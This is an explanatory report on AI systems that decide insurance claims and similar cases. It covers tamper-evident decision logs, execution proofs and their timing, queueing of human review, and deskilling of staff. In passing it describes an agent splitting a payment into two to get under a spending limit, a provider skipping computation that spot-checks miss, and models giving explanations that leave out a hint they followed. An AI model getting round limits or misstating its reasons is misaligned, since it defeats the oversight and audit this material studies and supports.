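# Verifiable records, speed and the loss of human expertise in organisations where AI makes decisions

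## What changes when an organisation lets AI decide?

In some of their work, insurers, software firms and transport companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to examine a case and recommend an outcome, and a person decides. In other work, the AI decides the case itself, and people review it afterwards or not at all. An organisation that moves from advice to decision saves labour and usually time. It also loses a person who could have explained the decision later and who would have got better at such cases by handling them. Regulators, customers and auditors may therefore ask for a record of each decision that outsiders can check. People often rely on intuition to answer two empirical questions: whether such records slow the work, and whether the remaining staff keep the knowledge to check anything.

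### Advice and decision at one insurer

An *AI-assisted decision* is one that a person makes after seeing an AI system's output. An *autonomous decision* is one that an AI system makes and carries out without a person approving that case beforehand. A decision is still autonomous if people only review it afterwards, as when a firm inspects a sample of last month's payments.

The German insurer Allianz does both. Its Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025, handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, seven AI agents (programs that plan and carry out steps of a task on their own) divide the work: planning, guarding the data, checking the customer's cover, comparing the claim with weather reports, looking for fraud, working out the payment and writing a summary.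 A claims handler then decides on the payment.

Pet insurance in Germany works differently. The customer uploads a document such as an invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. If the result is uncertain, the claim goes to a member of staff. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7 percent of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, with simple ones paid within a few hours. Both accounts are the company's own publicity, and neither gives an error rate.

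The line between AI-assisted and autonomous decisions is less firm than their definitions suggest. Allianz says in its account of Nemo that payout decisions are "never automated". Its later description of the Australian system says only that potential rejections go to experienced handlers, which leaves open whether a person still approves each payment. A person can also approve a case without examining it, which makes a nominally AI-assisted decision nearly autonomous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents answer so many requests for permission that they stop attending to what they permit.

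Most research on AI and human skill is about AI that gives advice, so its results apply only partly to AI that makes decisions. A doctor who reads an AI system's suggestion still sees the case, whereas a claims handler never sees the files that the system settles alone. People presumably lose more practice when the AI decides, but wrong suggestions cannot sway them because they receive none.

### Records, time and skill

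If nobody approved a case, anyone who questions it later must rely mainly on the record. A *verifiable decision record* is a protected account of a decision that lets a third party establish what the system did, under which rule and on whose authority. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides this into what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. A log that the system's operator can edit without detection fails on the last point, however detailed it is. An *execution proof* is narrower. It is evidence, from cryptography or trusted hardware, that a stated program or model produced a stated output. It can show that a particular model approved a claim, but not whether the claim deserved approval. *Review* is a person's examination of an AI decision or its record, before or after the decision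 takes effect.

*End-to-end time* runs from a case's arrival to its final, corrected outcome, and includes waiting, review and rework. In Allianz's Project Nemo, the agents bring a claim to the human reviewer in less than five minutes, yet Allianz gives the processing time as hours or a day. Customers would not notice if keeping a record added one second to the agents' work, but holding every claim for a second reader could easily add a day. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim in a minute and reverses the decision a month later, the end-to-end time is a month.

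The basic quantity on the human side is *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does a task without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), a mathematical model of how firms divide work between staff and AI, defines skill this way. A programmer's skill, for instance, is the rate at which she completes routine code correctly on her own. A firm draws on this skill when it needs a *fallback*, meaning the people or procedures that take over when the AI or an automated checker fails.

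Performance with the AI switched on is a poor substitute for this measure, because a doctor may do well with the system and learn little from the case. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites research on learning which finds that the effort that makes a task harder at the time can also help people retain what they learn, and argues that AI assistance may remove that effort.

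*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had, seen as a fall in unaided performance. *Failure to acquire skill* occurs when a newcomer never learns a skill because AI does the work that used to teach it. Greengrass calls this never-skilling and distinguishes it from mis-skilling, in which a person absorbs the AI's errors into her own later reasoning. A single test cannot distinguish deskilling from failure to acquire skill, because a handler who has forgotten a skill may score as badly on a set of claims as one who never learned it. Telling them apart requires an earlier measurement.

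### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation could weaken the human backup it depends on, and it predates current AI by decades. It mainly discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, where automatic controllers did the routine work and a human operator stood by.

Designers, she observed, automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves, and both fade without use. An operator who has only been watching may make the plant swing around its target value, as a beginner would, and then struggle to tell whether the fault or his own handling is to blame. Because something has probably already gone wrong by the time he takes over, he needs more skill than usual despite having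 had less practice.

Bainbridge doubted that teaching could easily make up for a lack of practice. In her view, people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, so those who learn in a classroom without practical exercises understand little and remember even less. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

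Bainbridge argues this but does not measure it. The studies she cites on manual control compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. She infers that experienced operators lose their skill when they only watch, based on the general principle that unused skills deteriorate. Her setting matches autonomous decisions better than most later research does, because the automatic controllers acted without an operator's approval. But operators may have only seconds to respond to a failing reactor, while an insurance claim can wait an afternoon. Bainbridge also granted that frequent alarms would give an operator plenty of practice. About half of the German pet claims were not fully automated in 2025, so handlers there probably still see many cases, though perhaps few of the easy ones.

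### Lost skill, lost track and deference

Suppose a claims handler takes over a disputed claim from the AI system and gets it wrong. The cause may be deskilling, meaning that she knew how to assess such a claim two years ago but no longer does.

She may instead know how to assess the claim but be unfamiliar with the file. Bainbridge treated this as a separate difficulty. An operator controlling a plant keeps track of its present state in what she called working storage, and operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to build it up. Later researchers use the term situation awareness for a person's understanding of what is currently happening. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a simulation in which thirty people controlled a changing task with varying amounts of automation, which failed several times.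 Having the machine carry out the task helped most while everything worked, but hurt recovery when the machine failed. Loss of long-held skill is unlikely to explain this result in a set of simulation trials. The automation carried out actions, as it does in autonomous decisions, but the operators had to recover a task in motion, so the result applies more to a live emergency than to a claim file that can wait.

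A handler who has the skill and knows the file may still accept the machine's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss what it fails to flag. It can arise when the AI gives advice and when people review decisions the AI has already made.

From outside, all of these look like a bad decision by a person working with AI, but they need different remedies. Refresher training will do little for a handler who just needed twenty minutes with the file. A fair test of deskilling is to give her a new claim, with the AI's answer hidden and enough time to read, and compare the result with her own earlier work. The word adds to the confusion because Bainbridge called a job "deskilled" when it had shrunk to monitoring, and a person can hold such a job with her own skills intact, at least for a while.

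### Two claims that could be false

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from the AI company Google DeepMind for handing tasks to AI agents, warns that verification may add delay and computing costs, which it calls a "reliability premium". It also warns that people who delegate may lose so much proficiency that they can still assign a task but not judge the result, and that juniors may lose the narrow, repetitive tasks from which they used to learn. The paper presents these effects as possibilities and does not measure them.

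The claim about speed is that requiring a verifiable record for each decision lengthens the time a case takes from start to finish. The right comparison is with the same AI system making the same decisions without the requirement. Comparing it with the manual office it replaced would wrongly attribute the AI's speed to the record. The claim is false if producing the record takes negligible time compared with the rest of the process, or if good records save as much time in disputes and corrections as they take to produce.

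The claim about expertise is that relying on AI decisions makes people perform worse unaided than they otherwise would. It is false if claims handlers who stopped making decisions do as well on unaided cases, a year or five years later, as comparable colleagues who carried on, and if newcomers still reach the old standard. An organisation can also lose expertise because experienced people leave and nobody replaces them, which may matter just as much even though no individual has lost a skill. Either kind of loss could be real but too small to matter.

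The claims are linked because a record is useful only if someone can judge it. Some checks need little expertise, and a program can confirm that an approval exists or that a file has not changed since. Judging whether a vet's invoice describes an illness that the policy covers may need somebody who knows about such invoices. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, takes the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. Suitable logs can establish that a named person authorised a given message to a given recipient, but what the approver understood stays "out of reach". Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but the operators could write down numbers without taking them in. If expertise declines, an organisation may keep paying for records that it can make less use of. Reading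 records might also give people the practice they need to stay skilled. Mitchell and colleagues expect the reverse under current designs, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer", though their position paper draws largely on studies of people using AI assistance.

### An insurer with 1,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system that settles 1,000 claims a day and gets 2 percent of them, or 20 claims, wrong. A human check takes 6 minutes, so one reviewer can check 80 claims in an 8-hour day. Reviewers find 80 percent of the errors in the claims they check.

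Checking every claim would take twelve and a half reviewers a total of 100 hours a day, and they would find 16 of the 20 errors. If they checked claims before payment and could stop it, the insurer would no longer be letting its AI decide, and every claim would have to wait for review. Checking after payment would keep the decisions autonomous, but some wrong payments would already have gone out. Eighty claims picked at random each day would contain 1.6 errors on average, and a single reviewer would find about 1.3 of them.

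The example treats all errors as equally serious and equally hard to spot, and it ignores the sound decisions that a reviewer might wrongly overturn. In it, an outside observer also knows the true error rate, which a real insurer would not know.

Suppose the reviewers' skill declines, and after some years they find 60 percent of the errors they meet instead of 80. With every claim checked, they now catch 12 errors a day, and the number they miss doubles from 4 to 8. The records look as complete as before, each with a reviewer's name on it. The insurer's statistics show that the errors found have dropped from 16 a day to 12, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the AI.

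## What makes a decision record verifiable, and how long does it take to produce?

Suppose a customer disputes a refused claim eight months after the insurer's AI system decided it, and the insurer gives its log to an outside auditor. How much the auditor can establish depends on which details the software recorded at the time and whether anyone could have changed them since. Keeping a well-protected log adds milliseconds to a decision. Proving that a particular AI model produced the decision can take from a fraction of a second to several minutes, depending on whom the auditor is willing to trust, but the slowest proofs can be generated after the customer has had an answer.

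### Five conditions for a useful record

Nian and colleagues list five conditions that an AI agent's record must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict on what the agent did. The conditions are meant for agents that act through software tools, such as a payment system or a database, so they fit autonomous decisions with little adjustment.

The auditor must be able to recover exactly what the agent did. A log line stating that the agent queried the policy database is of little use without the query and the answer. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that are logged and the share of necessary details recorded for each one.

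The record must also cover the whole run, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. For example, an agent might try to pay 900 euros, hit a spending limit of 500 and then send two payments of 450. If the log contained only the successful payments, they would look routine.

Someone must be able to determine from the record whether the action complied with a stated policy and who was responsible for it. Responsibility easily becomes hard to trace when agents pass work to each other. For example, a log might contain a fraud-checking agent's request to an outside database but omit the planning agent that ordered the request.

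Finally, the evidence needs protection, which Nian and colleagues grade from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can edit entries without leaving a trace. A level 1 log prevents deletion and reordering, level 2 links the entries in a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check. The other four conditions depend on this one, but only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered cryptographic protection.

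### A claim with no approval field

Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve any payment above 1,000 euros before it goes out. Its log holds the amount, payment time, invoice, model version and outcome of each claim, but the developers never created a field for approvals.

In March the system pays a claim of 1,400 euros. A handler may have approved it in another program, or nobody may have looked at it. The log would be identical in both cases, so the auditor cannot find that the insurer complied or that it broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a policy undecidable from the record and prove a short proposition about it. Let *F* be the set of fields that policy π requires, and let *S* be the steps in the log *L* whose records could help to decide it. If even one field in *F* is absent from the record of every step in *S*, then

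π(*L*) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means undecidable. They describe this as "not a deep result", but it has an expensive consequence. The fault lies in the design of the log, so it affects every payment above 1,000 euros since the software went live, and logging more events of the same kind will not help. The same log could still settle whether any payment exceeded 5,000 euros, because that policy requires only the amount.

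The proposition covers only rules that a program can check, not judgements such as whether an invoice describes an insured illness. An auditor cannot check those judgements afterwards from the log alone. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical signals in the text agents write. These signals can partly reveal which agent wrote a passage after the logs are gone, but they cannot recover an approval that nobody recorded.

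### Checking a claim about every decision

Insurers, like other firms, tend to make general claims, such as "a person approves every payment above 1,000 euros". Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records from named writers.

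The insurer's statement fails this test. The insurer could make it auditable by stating that every payment above 1,000 euros between 1 and 31 March met version 3 of the approval policy. The auditor would then compare the agent's log with the approval server's log and the bank's list of payments, and a single unapproved payment would refute the claim.

Refuting a claim that every payment had the required approval takes less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated payment without an approval refutes the claim, even if other records are missing, provided the approval log is complete for the relevant time. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every payment in the period and that each one had the required approval. If the auditor can neither refute nor support the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

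Zhao asks who writes each record because an agent often logs its own approvals. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's chat window shows a user's confirmation of one of the firm's external emails, but the separate server that issues permissions holds no approval for that email's recipient and attachment. The email breaks the firm's policy despite the logged confirmation. For an insurer, the equivalent would be an "OK" for a payment in the agent's window with no approval on the server for that payee and amount.

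### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. If someone changes the data, the fingerprint changes too, and with a good function nobody can in practice find other data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026), a proposal for packaging the capabilities of AI agents, gives the formula

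*H*ₜ = SHA-256(*H*ₜ₋₁ ‖ Eventₜ ‖ SnapshotHash).

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, ‖ joins the pieces end to end, and the last term is another fingerprint, presumably of the system's state.

A toy function shows how the linking works. It starts with 1. For each payment, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the amount in euros, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint.

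| Entry | Payment | Calculation before dividing by 997 | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €240 | 31 × 1 + 240 = 271 | 271 |
| 2 | €90 | 31 × 271 + 90 = 8,491 | 515 |
| 3 | €410 | 31 × 515 + 410 = 16,375 | 423 |

Suppose someone now changes the second payment from 90 to 900 euros. Recalculating entry 2 gives 328, which does not match the stored 515. If the forger replaces 515 with 328, recalculating entry 3 gives 608 instead of the stored 423. The forger then has to replace that value too and, in a longer chain, the stored value of every later entry.

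A forger who controls the whole log can do exactly that, and the chain will then be consistent again. Somebody outside the firm can detect the forgery only if they noted the final 423 beforehand. Zhao accordingly requires another party to hold such a checkpoint before an auditor accepts a claim about tampering. (The toy function is also far too weak for real use, since a payment of 1,087 euros in entry 2 would give 515 too.)

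Deleting the newest log entries without detection is easier than altering old ones. In a short test, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, changed the identity, model, time, tool or arguments in a log entry. The check detected each change at that entry but did not detect entries missing from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should have been. A recent checkpoint would solve that problem, but an auditor would still need the bank's list of payments to find any that the software never logged.

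### What signatures, hardware and proofs establish

A *digital signature* is a code that someone calculates from data with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data, but not that the data are true. If an insurer signs a false entry, the signature is still valid. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts from AI providers, calling such a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

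*Trusted hardware* is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement proving which program ran there and that it was unaltered. The auditor has to trust the chip's design and manufacturer, and researchers have extracted keys from such hardware. An insurer that runs its own model can use this method directly. If it calls an AI company's model over the internet, it can route the traffic through a proxy on trusted hardware, which certifies the request and the reply. The proxy handles both in readable form, so the customer's privacy then depends on the hardware as well.

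*Web proofs* remove the need to show anybody else the traffic. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes how a notary, an independent service, helps set up the encrypted connection between the firm and the AI company. Neither the firm nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and only the firm can read the contents. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, and the firm can later reveal selected parts of it. If the notary is honest, the result proves that the named server sent that reply to that request. It does not prove which model the AI company ran behind the server. The method also does not yet guard against replayed or selectively presented results, so the firm could ask the same question five times and present only the answer it liked.

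A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The AI company publishes a commitment to its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and attaches to each reply a proof that this model produced it from the given input. The auditor does not have to trust any chip or notary. But a reply based on a forged vet's invoice will still have a valid proof, and Song says his own system does not protect against false information from outside tools.

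Many of these proofs also apply to a modified version of the model. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, but proof systems work with whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts a model into a whole-number version and proves what that version did. On one text collection, the original and converted versions of a model with 32 billion weights chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) at 86.3 percent of positions. Converting two other models lowered their scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than 2 percentage points, so the converted model may be good enough to decide claims. The insurer would have to use it for the actual decisions, though, because a proof about the converted model does not show what the original did.

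### Logging adds milliseconds

Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a firewall between an agent and its tools. Aegis intercepts each tool call, scans its contents, applies the firm's policies and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. The insurer's 6-minute human check takes about 43,000 times as long as the median.

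The hash chain seems to cause very little of this kind of delay. *Governed MCP* (2026), a system for controlling agents' tool calls, took 0.73 microseconds (millionths of a second) to write a chained entry, but 358 milliseconds to judge with a language model whether a call was acceptable. Signatures take longer than hashes but still add little delay. The checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, mostly to verify signatures. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports 2.7 milliseconds per execution in a prototype on one machine, including 1.1 for the policy decision and 0.8 for sealing the record.

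Measurements from a working product are useful because prototypes can make a method look better than it is. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed a product in which an agent prepares quarterly reports. Writing an audit entry to the database took a median of 6.34 milliseconds. All the governance checks together took 69.4 milliseconds per round, about 0.1 percent of the total 62.9 seconds.

Developers made all these measurements on their own systems, and the laptop tests in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* did not include heavy traffic. The systems recorded actions that agents took with tools, mostly without a person approving them. The figures should also apply when a person decides with AI assistance, because writing an entry takes the same computation whoever decides. Even if the true delays were a hundred times longer than measured, logging would add less than one second per action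 for *Proof of Execution* and Aegis.

False alarms could cause more delay than logging. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. If a person had to spend six minutes releasing each flagged call, the delay averaged over all 500 calls would be 4.3 seconds per call, about 500 times the software's overhead.

### Hardware and web proofs add up to a few seconds

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that fetches market data, asks a language model what to buy or sell and carries out the trade autonomously. A decision took 4.20 seconds on average when a trusted-hardware proxy authenticated the model's replies, and 5.80 seconds when web proofs did. They ran each version 20 times, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds for both.

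They give no time for the same agent without authentication, so we can't tell from these totals how much delay either method caused. The closest comparison is a separate test with the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a short fixed message. A direct call took 1.80 seconds, a call through the proxy took 1.97, and a first call with a web proof took 2.46. Across the models they tested, the proxy added at most about 20 percent to the call time. If that also held for the trading agent, a decision without authentication would have taken between 3.5 and 4.2 seconds, and the web proof would have added roughly 1.6 to 2.3 seconds.

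Long conversations take longer to authenticate because each request contains the whole conversation so far, which adds to the notary's work. By the 32nd message, a call with a web proof took 6.61 seconds. A claim that needs only one or two calls to the model would avoid most of this added time, although a claim with a long medical file might not.

### Zero-knowledge and similar proofs can take minutes

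Until recently, proofs of the model's own calculation were too slow for most business use. In March 2025, Polyhedra (2025), a company that sells proof technology, announced a proving time of about 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on a single processor core. At that rate, a 100-token explanation would take more than four hours to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a measured time of 388.3 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

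The same paper proposes a much faster alternative. Its software commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network, which a checker verifies in about 12 milliseconds. The guarantee is presumably weaker, because the checker doesn't examine the rest of the calculation.

The AI company Anthropic published a faster full proof system, FlashProve, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a high-end graphics processor (GPU), for a model with 400 billion parameters. Verifying a proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*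 (2026) reports that Anthropic compared FlashProve with an earlier system, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

At 110 tokens per second, a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest that FlashProve accepts, uses about 9 seconds of GPU time. FlashProve reaches that throughput in batches of 24 requests, Solberg notes, so a single customer could wait much longer. If a whole batch finishes together, each proof takes nearly four minutes to arrive. By default, a proof covers only one token of output, which could be enough for a bare "pay" or "refuse" but not for a written explanation.

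Solberg's own system proves whole replies and accepts longer files, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are public. On one GPU, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proving 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, which is longer than the insurer's human check. If each of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims were 4,096 tokens long, the proofs would cost about 64 dollars a day and occupy one GPU for almost 26 hours, so the insurer would need a second one.

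Song instead spot-checks the calculations of the unmodified model. This avoids the problem of proving a converted version, but at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation on every response and still pass. One proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450.2 seconds of GPU time.

These tests timed proofs of model-generated text rather than of business decisions, so the times apply equally to a recommendation that a person reads and a decision that takes effect at once. Proving lengthens end-to-end time only if the firm waits for the proof before acting. Song's system generates proofs in the background after the reply has gone out. An insurer could pay a claim immediately and store the proof ten minutes later, but it would have to recover the money if the proof failed.

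### Running the model again

An auditor who has the model can skip the proof and run the same claim through it again. This works only if the model gives the same answer to the same input, and ordinary AI servers do not guarantee that. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum slightly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of addition. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference may change which one the model selects, and all the text after it can change too.

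The usual remedy is to fix the order of calculation whatever the size of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) found that, with 32 requests running together, this raised the time to generate one token for each request from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. *CoRun*'s own scheduling method reduced it to 32.6 milliseconds. At these speeds, a 500-token decision would take about 10 seconds normally, 44 seconds with the usual remedy and 16 seconds with *CoRun*.

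Some of this delay may also affect other customers. When *LLM-42* (2026) ran 11 requests together and only one needed a reproducible answer, the server's total output fell by 56 percent because the whole batch had to use the slower method. An insurer with its own server might accept that at quiet times. The problem is bigger for an insurer that buys access to a closed model, because its auditor would need the weights, the full input and the random seed used to choose the model's words.

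The table compares the main figures with the insurer's 6-minute check. The trading agent's times include the decision, while the others cover only the additional work.

| Method | What the time covers | Time | Share of 6 minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check with signed log | One tool call, median | 8.3 ms | 0.002% | Nian and colleagues |
| All governance checks | One round of report writing, median | 69.4 ms | 0.02% | *Persona-Execution Separation* |
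| Trusted-hardware proxy | One whole trading decision | 4.20 s | 1.2% | Grigor and colleagues |
| Web proof | One whole trading decision | 5.80 s | 1.6% | Grigor and colleagues |
| Reproducible output, usual remedy | 500 tokens, calculated | 34.5 s | 10% | *CoRun* |
| Reproducible output, new scheduling | 500 tokens, calculated | 6.6 s | 2% | *CoRun* |
| Proof of a whole-number model | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 26% | Solberg |
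| Proof of a whole-number model | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 111% | Solberg |

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Suppose the record of a refused claim includes the AI system's explanation that the dog fell ill before the policy began. A hash chain can show that nobody has altered the explanation, and an execution proof can show that the model wrote it, but the date of the illness may still have played no part in the refusal.

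To test whether a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer, researchers have put a hint about the answer in the question. Models often followed the hint and then gave an explanation that did not mention it. These were test questions, so the experiments do not show how often the same thing happens in claims work. They do give an auditor reason not to assume that a model's written explanation describes how it reached a decision.

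The auditor can test the explanation by changing the fact it relies on, moving the start of the illness to a month after the policy began, and running the claim again. If the system still refuses, the date probably did not decide the matter, although a claim can also fail for two separate reasons. The test is much more informative when the output is reproducible, because otherwise the answer might have changed by chance. The insurer could also avoid part of the problem by having the model only extract the two dates and an ordinary program compare them. The rule in the log would then be the actual reason for the refusal, and the auditor would still have to check whether the model had read the dates correctly.

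### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that AI systems classed as high-risk can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to keep any logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have a similar duty.

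The EU postponed these duties in 2026. Zhao reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not list pet insurance, so a system that settles vets' bills would probably fall outside it.

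Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. It also does not require hash chains or signatures. A health insurer could therefore log every premium its AI system sets without recording who approved it. A six-month retention period may also be too short, since a customer who complained after eight months might find that the provider had lawfully deleted the log.

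## When does human checking set the pace?

Producing a record need not delay a decision for long, but a required human check can, because the case waits until someone reviews it. When every case must go through several steps, the slowest step limits how many the process can finish. If each of the hypothetical insurer's 1,000 daily claims needed a check before payment, a single reviewer would limit the insurer to 80 claims a day, even if the AI became ten times faster.

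The insurer needs 12.5 reviewers to keep up with its claims. With 12, it can check 960 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 40 a day. After 25 working days, 1,000 claims are waiting, and a new claim waits just over a working day. With 13 reviewers, the insurer can check 1,040 claims a day and keeps up.

### How long a claim waits

Reviewers who can keep up on average still build up a queue, because claims arrive unevenly. The simplest queue formula gives the average time a claim spends with a single reviewer, including both the wait and the check:

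*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of claims the reviewer can check in a day and *λ* is the number that arrive. If 72 claims arrive each day, *W* is 1/(80 − 72), or an eighth of a working day, which is one hour. If 79 arrive, *W* is a full working day of eight hours. The workload has grown by about 10 percent and the time has grown eightfold, although the check itself still takes six minutes on average. At 80 claims a day the queue has no stable average and tends to keep growing, because the reviewer can never make up the time she loses in quiet spells.

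The formula holds if claims arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, and one reviewer checks them in order. Checking times must also follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. Nobody may withdraw a claim, and the queue must have run long enough to settle down.

Real claims break some of these conditions. A power cut can produce hundreds of spoiled-food claims at once, which lengthens the wait. The wait is shorter when checks vary less in length. If every check took exactly six minutes, a claim would spend 33 minutes with the reviewer at 72 claims a day, instead of an hour. At 79 claims a day, a queue that started empty would take many months to approach its average delay of a full working day, so a manager might not notice the problem early. The formula also counts only working hours, so it leaves out the weekend wait for a claim that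 arrives on Friday evening.

Delays are much shorter when reviewers share a queue. Under the same assumptions, if 13 reviewers shared all 1,000 claims, each claim would take an average of 16 minutes, including the wait, even though each reviewer would be busy 96 percent of the time. Checking every claim is therefore expensive but need not be slow. Long delays begin when the insurer has slightly too few reviewers.

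### Before payment, after payment, or only some claims

The insurer can also change which claims people check and when. The table assumes, as before, that 20 of the 1,000 claims are wrong and that reviewers find 80 percent of the errors in the claims they check. The last row also assumes that the AI system flags the 100 claims for which its confidence is lowest, and that these include 12 of the 20 errors.

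| Claims that people check | Reviewers needed | Claims that wait | Errors found | Errors found before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before payment | 12.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 16 |
| All, after payment | 12.5 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Random 10 percent, after payment | 1.25 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Riskiest 10 percent, before payment | 1.25 | 100 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

When reviewers check claims after payment, the system still makes the decisions on its own, so a shortage of reviewers delays corrections instead of payments. But a customer whose claim the system wrongly refused has to wait for a reviewer, and that wait is part of her end-to-end time.

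A random sample gives a good estimate of how often the system errs but misses most individual errors. If each claim has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. On average, though, the sample will contain only 2 of the day's 20 errors. Sampling can also reveal a sudden rise in errors. Suppose a software fault makes another 50 claims wrong in one day. The sample would contain about 5 of them, and reviewers who normally find one or two errors a day would find five or six.

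Checking only risky claims catches more errors for the same work, provided the insurer can tell which claims are risky. Allianz's German pet insurance does something similar when it sends uncertain results to staff. But an AI system can be confident and wrong, and in the example 8 errors are among the 900 claims that nobody checks. If the flags were no better than chance, 100 customers would have waited for checks that could find only 2 errors. The insurer could test the flags by also checking a small random sample of the unflagged claims.

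### Why checking may become the expensive part

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human checking will hold back more and more of the economy as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their account, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long it takes to learn whether a decision was right.

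Suppose a reviewer costs the insurer 40 euros an hour, so a six-minute check costs 4 euros. If the AI's cost per claim falls from 1 euro to 10 cents, checking rises from 80 to 98 percent of the total cost. Further savings on the AI would then barely reduce the cost of a checked claim.

Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the distance between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify. This gap determines the *verifiable share*, roughly the part of the agents' output that people can afford to check. If an insurer has one reviewer who can check 80 of its 1,000 claims, the share is 8 percent. If the insurer grows to 10,000 claims without hiring more reviewers, the share falls to 0.8 percent.

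They predict that firms will often deploy unverified work instead of waiting for people to check it. A firm that does this keeps the savings, while customers or the public bear part of the harm. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the customer does not complain, the insurer saves both the cost of the check and the payment.

Catalini and colleagues assume the shapes of the two cost curves. They present the widening gap as a result, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that one cost falls quickly and the other cannot. Their prediction about unverified work also depends on competitive pressure and on firms not paying the full cost of their errors. Liability rules, which they recommend, could change that.

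The assumption about verification is easier to doubt, because checking a system does not always require a person to read every case. An ordinary program can confirm that an approval exists. A random sample of a given size estimates the error rate of a million claims about as precisely as that of ten thousand. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect better monitoring tools to let people verify more. Their assumption is more plausible where each error matters, because sampling does not catch errors that affect customers outside the sample.

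### Twice as many pull requests at one company

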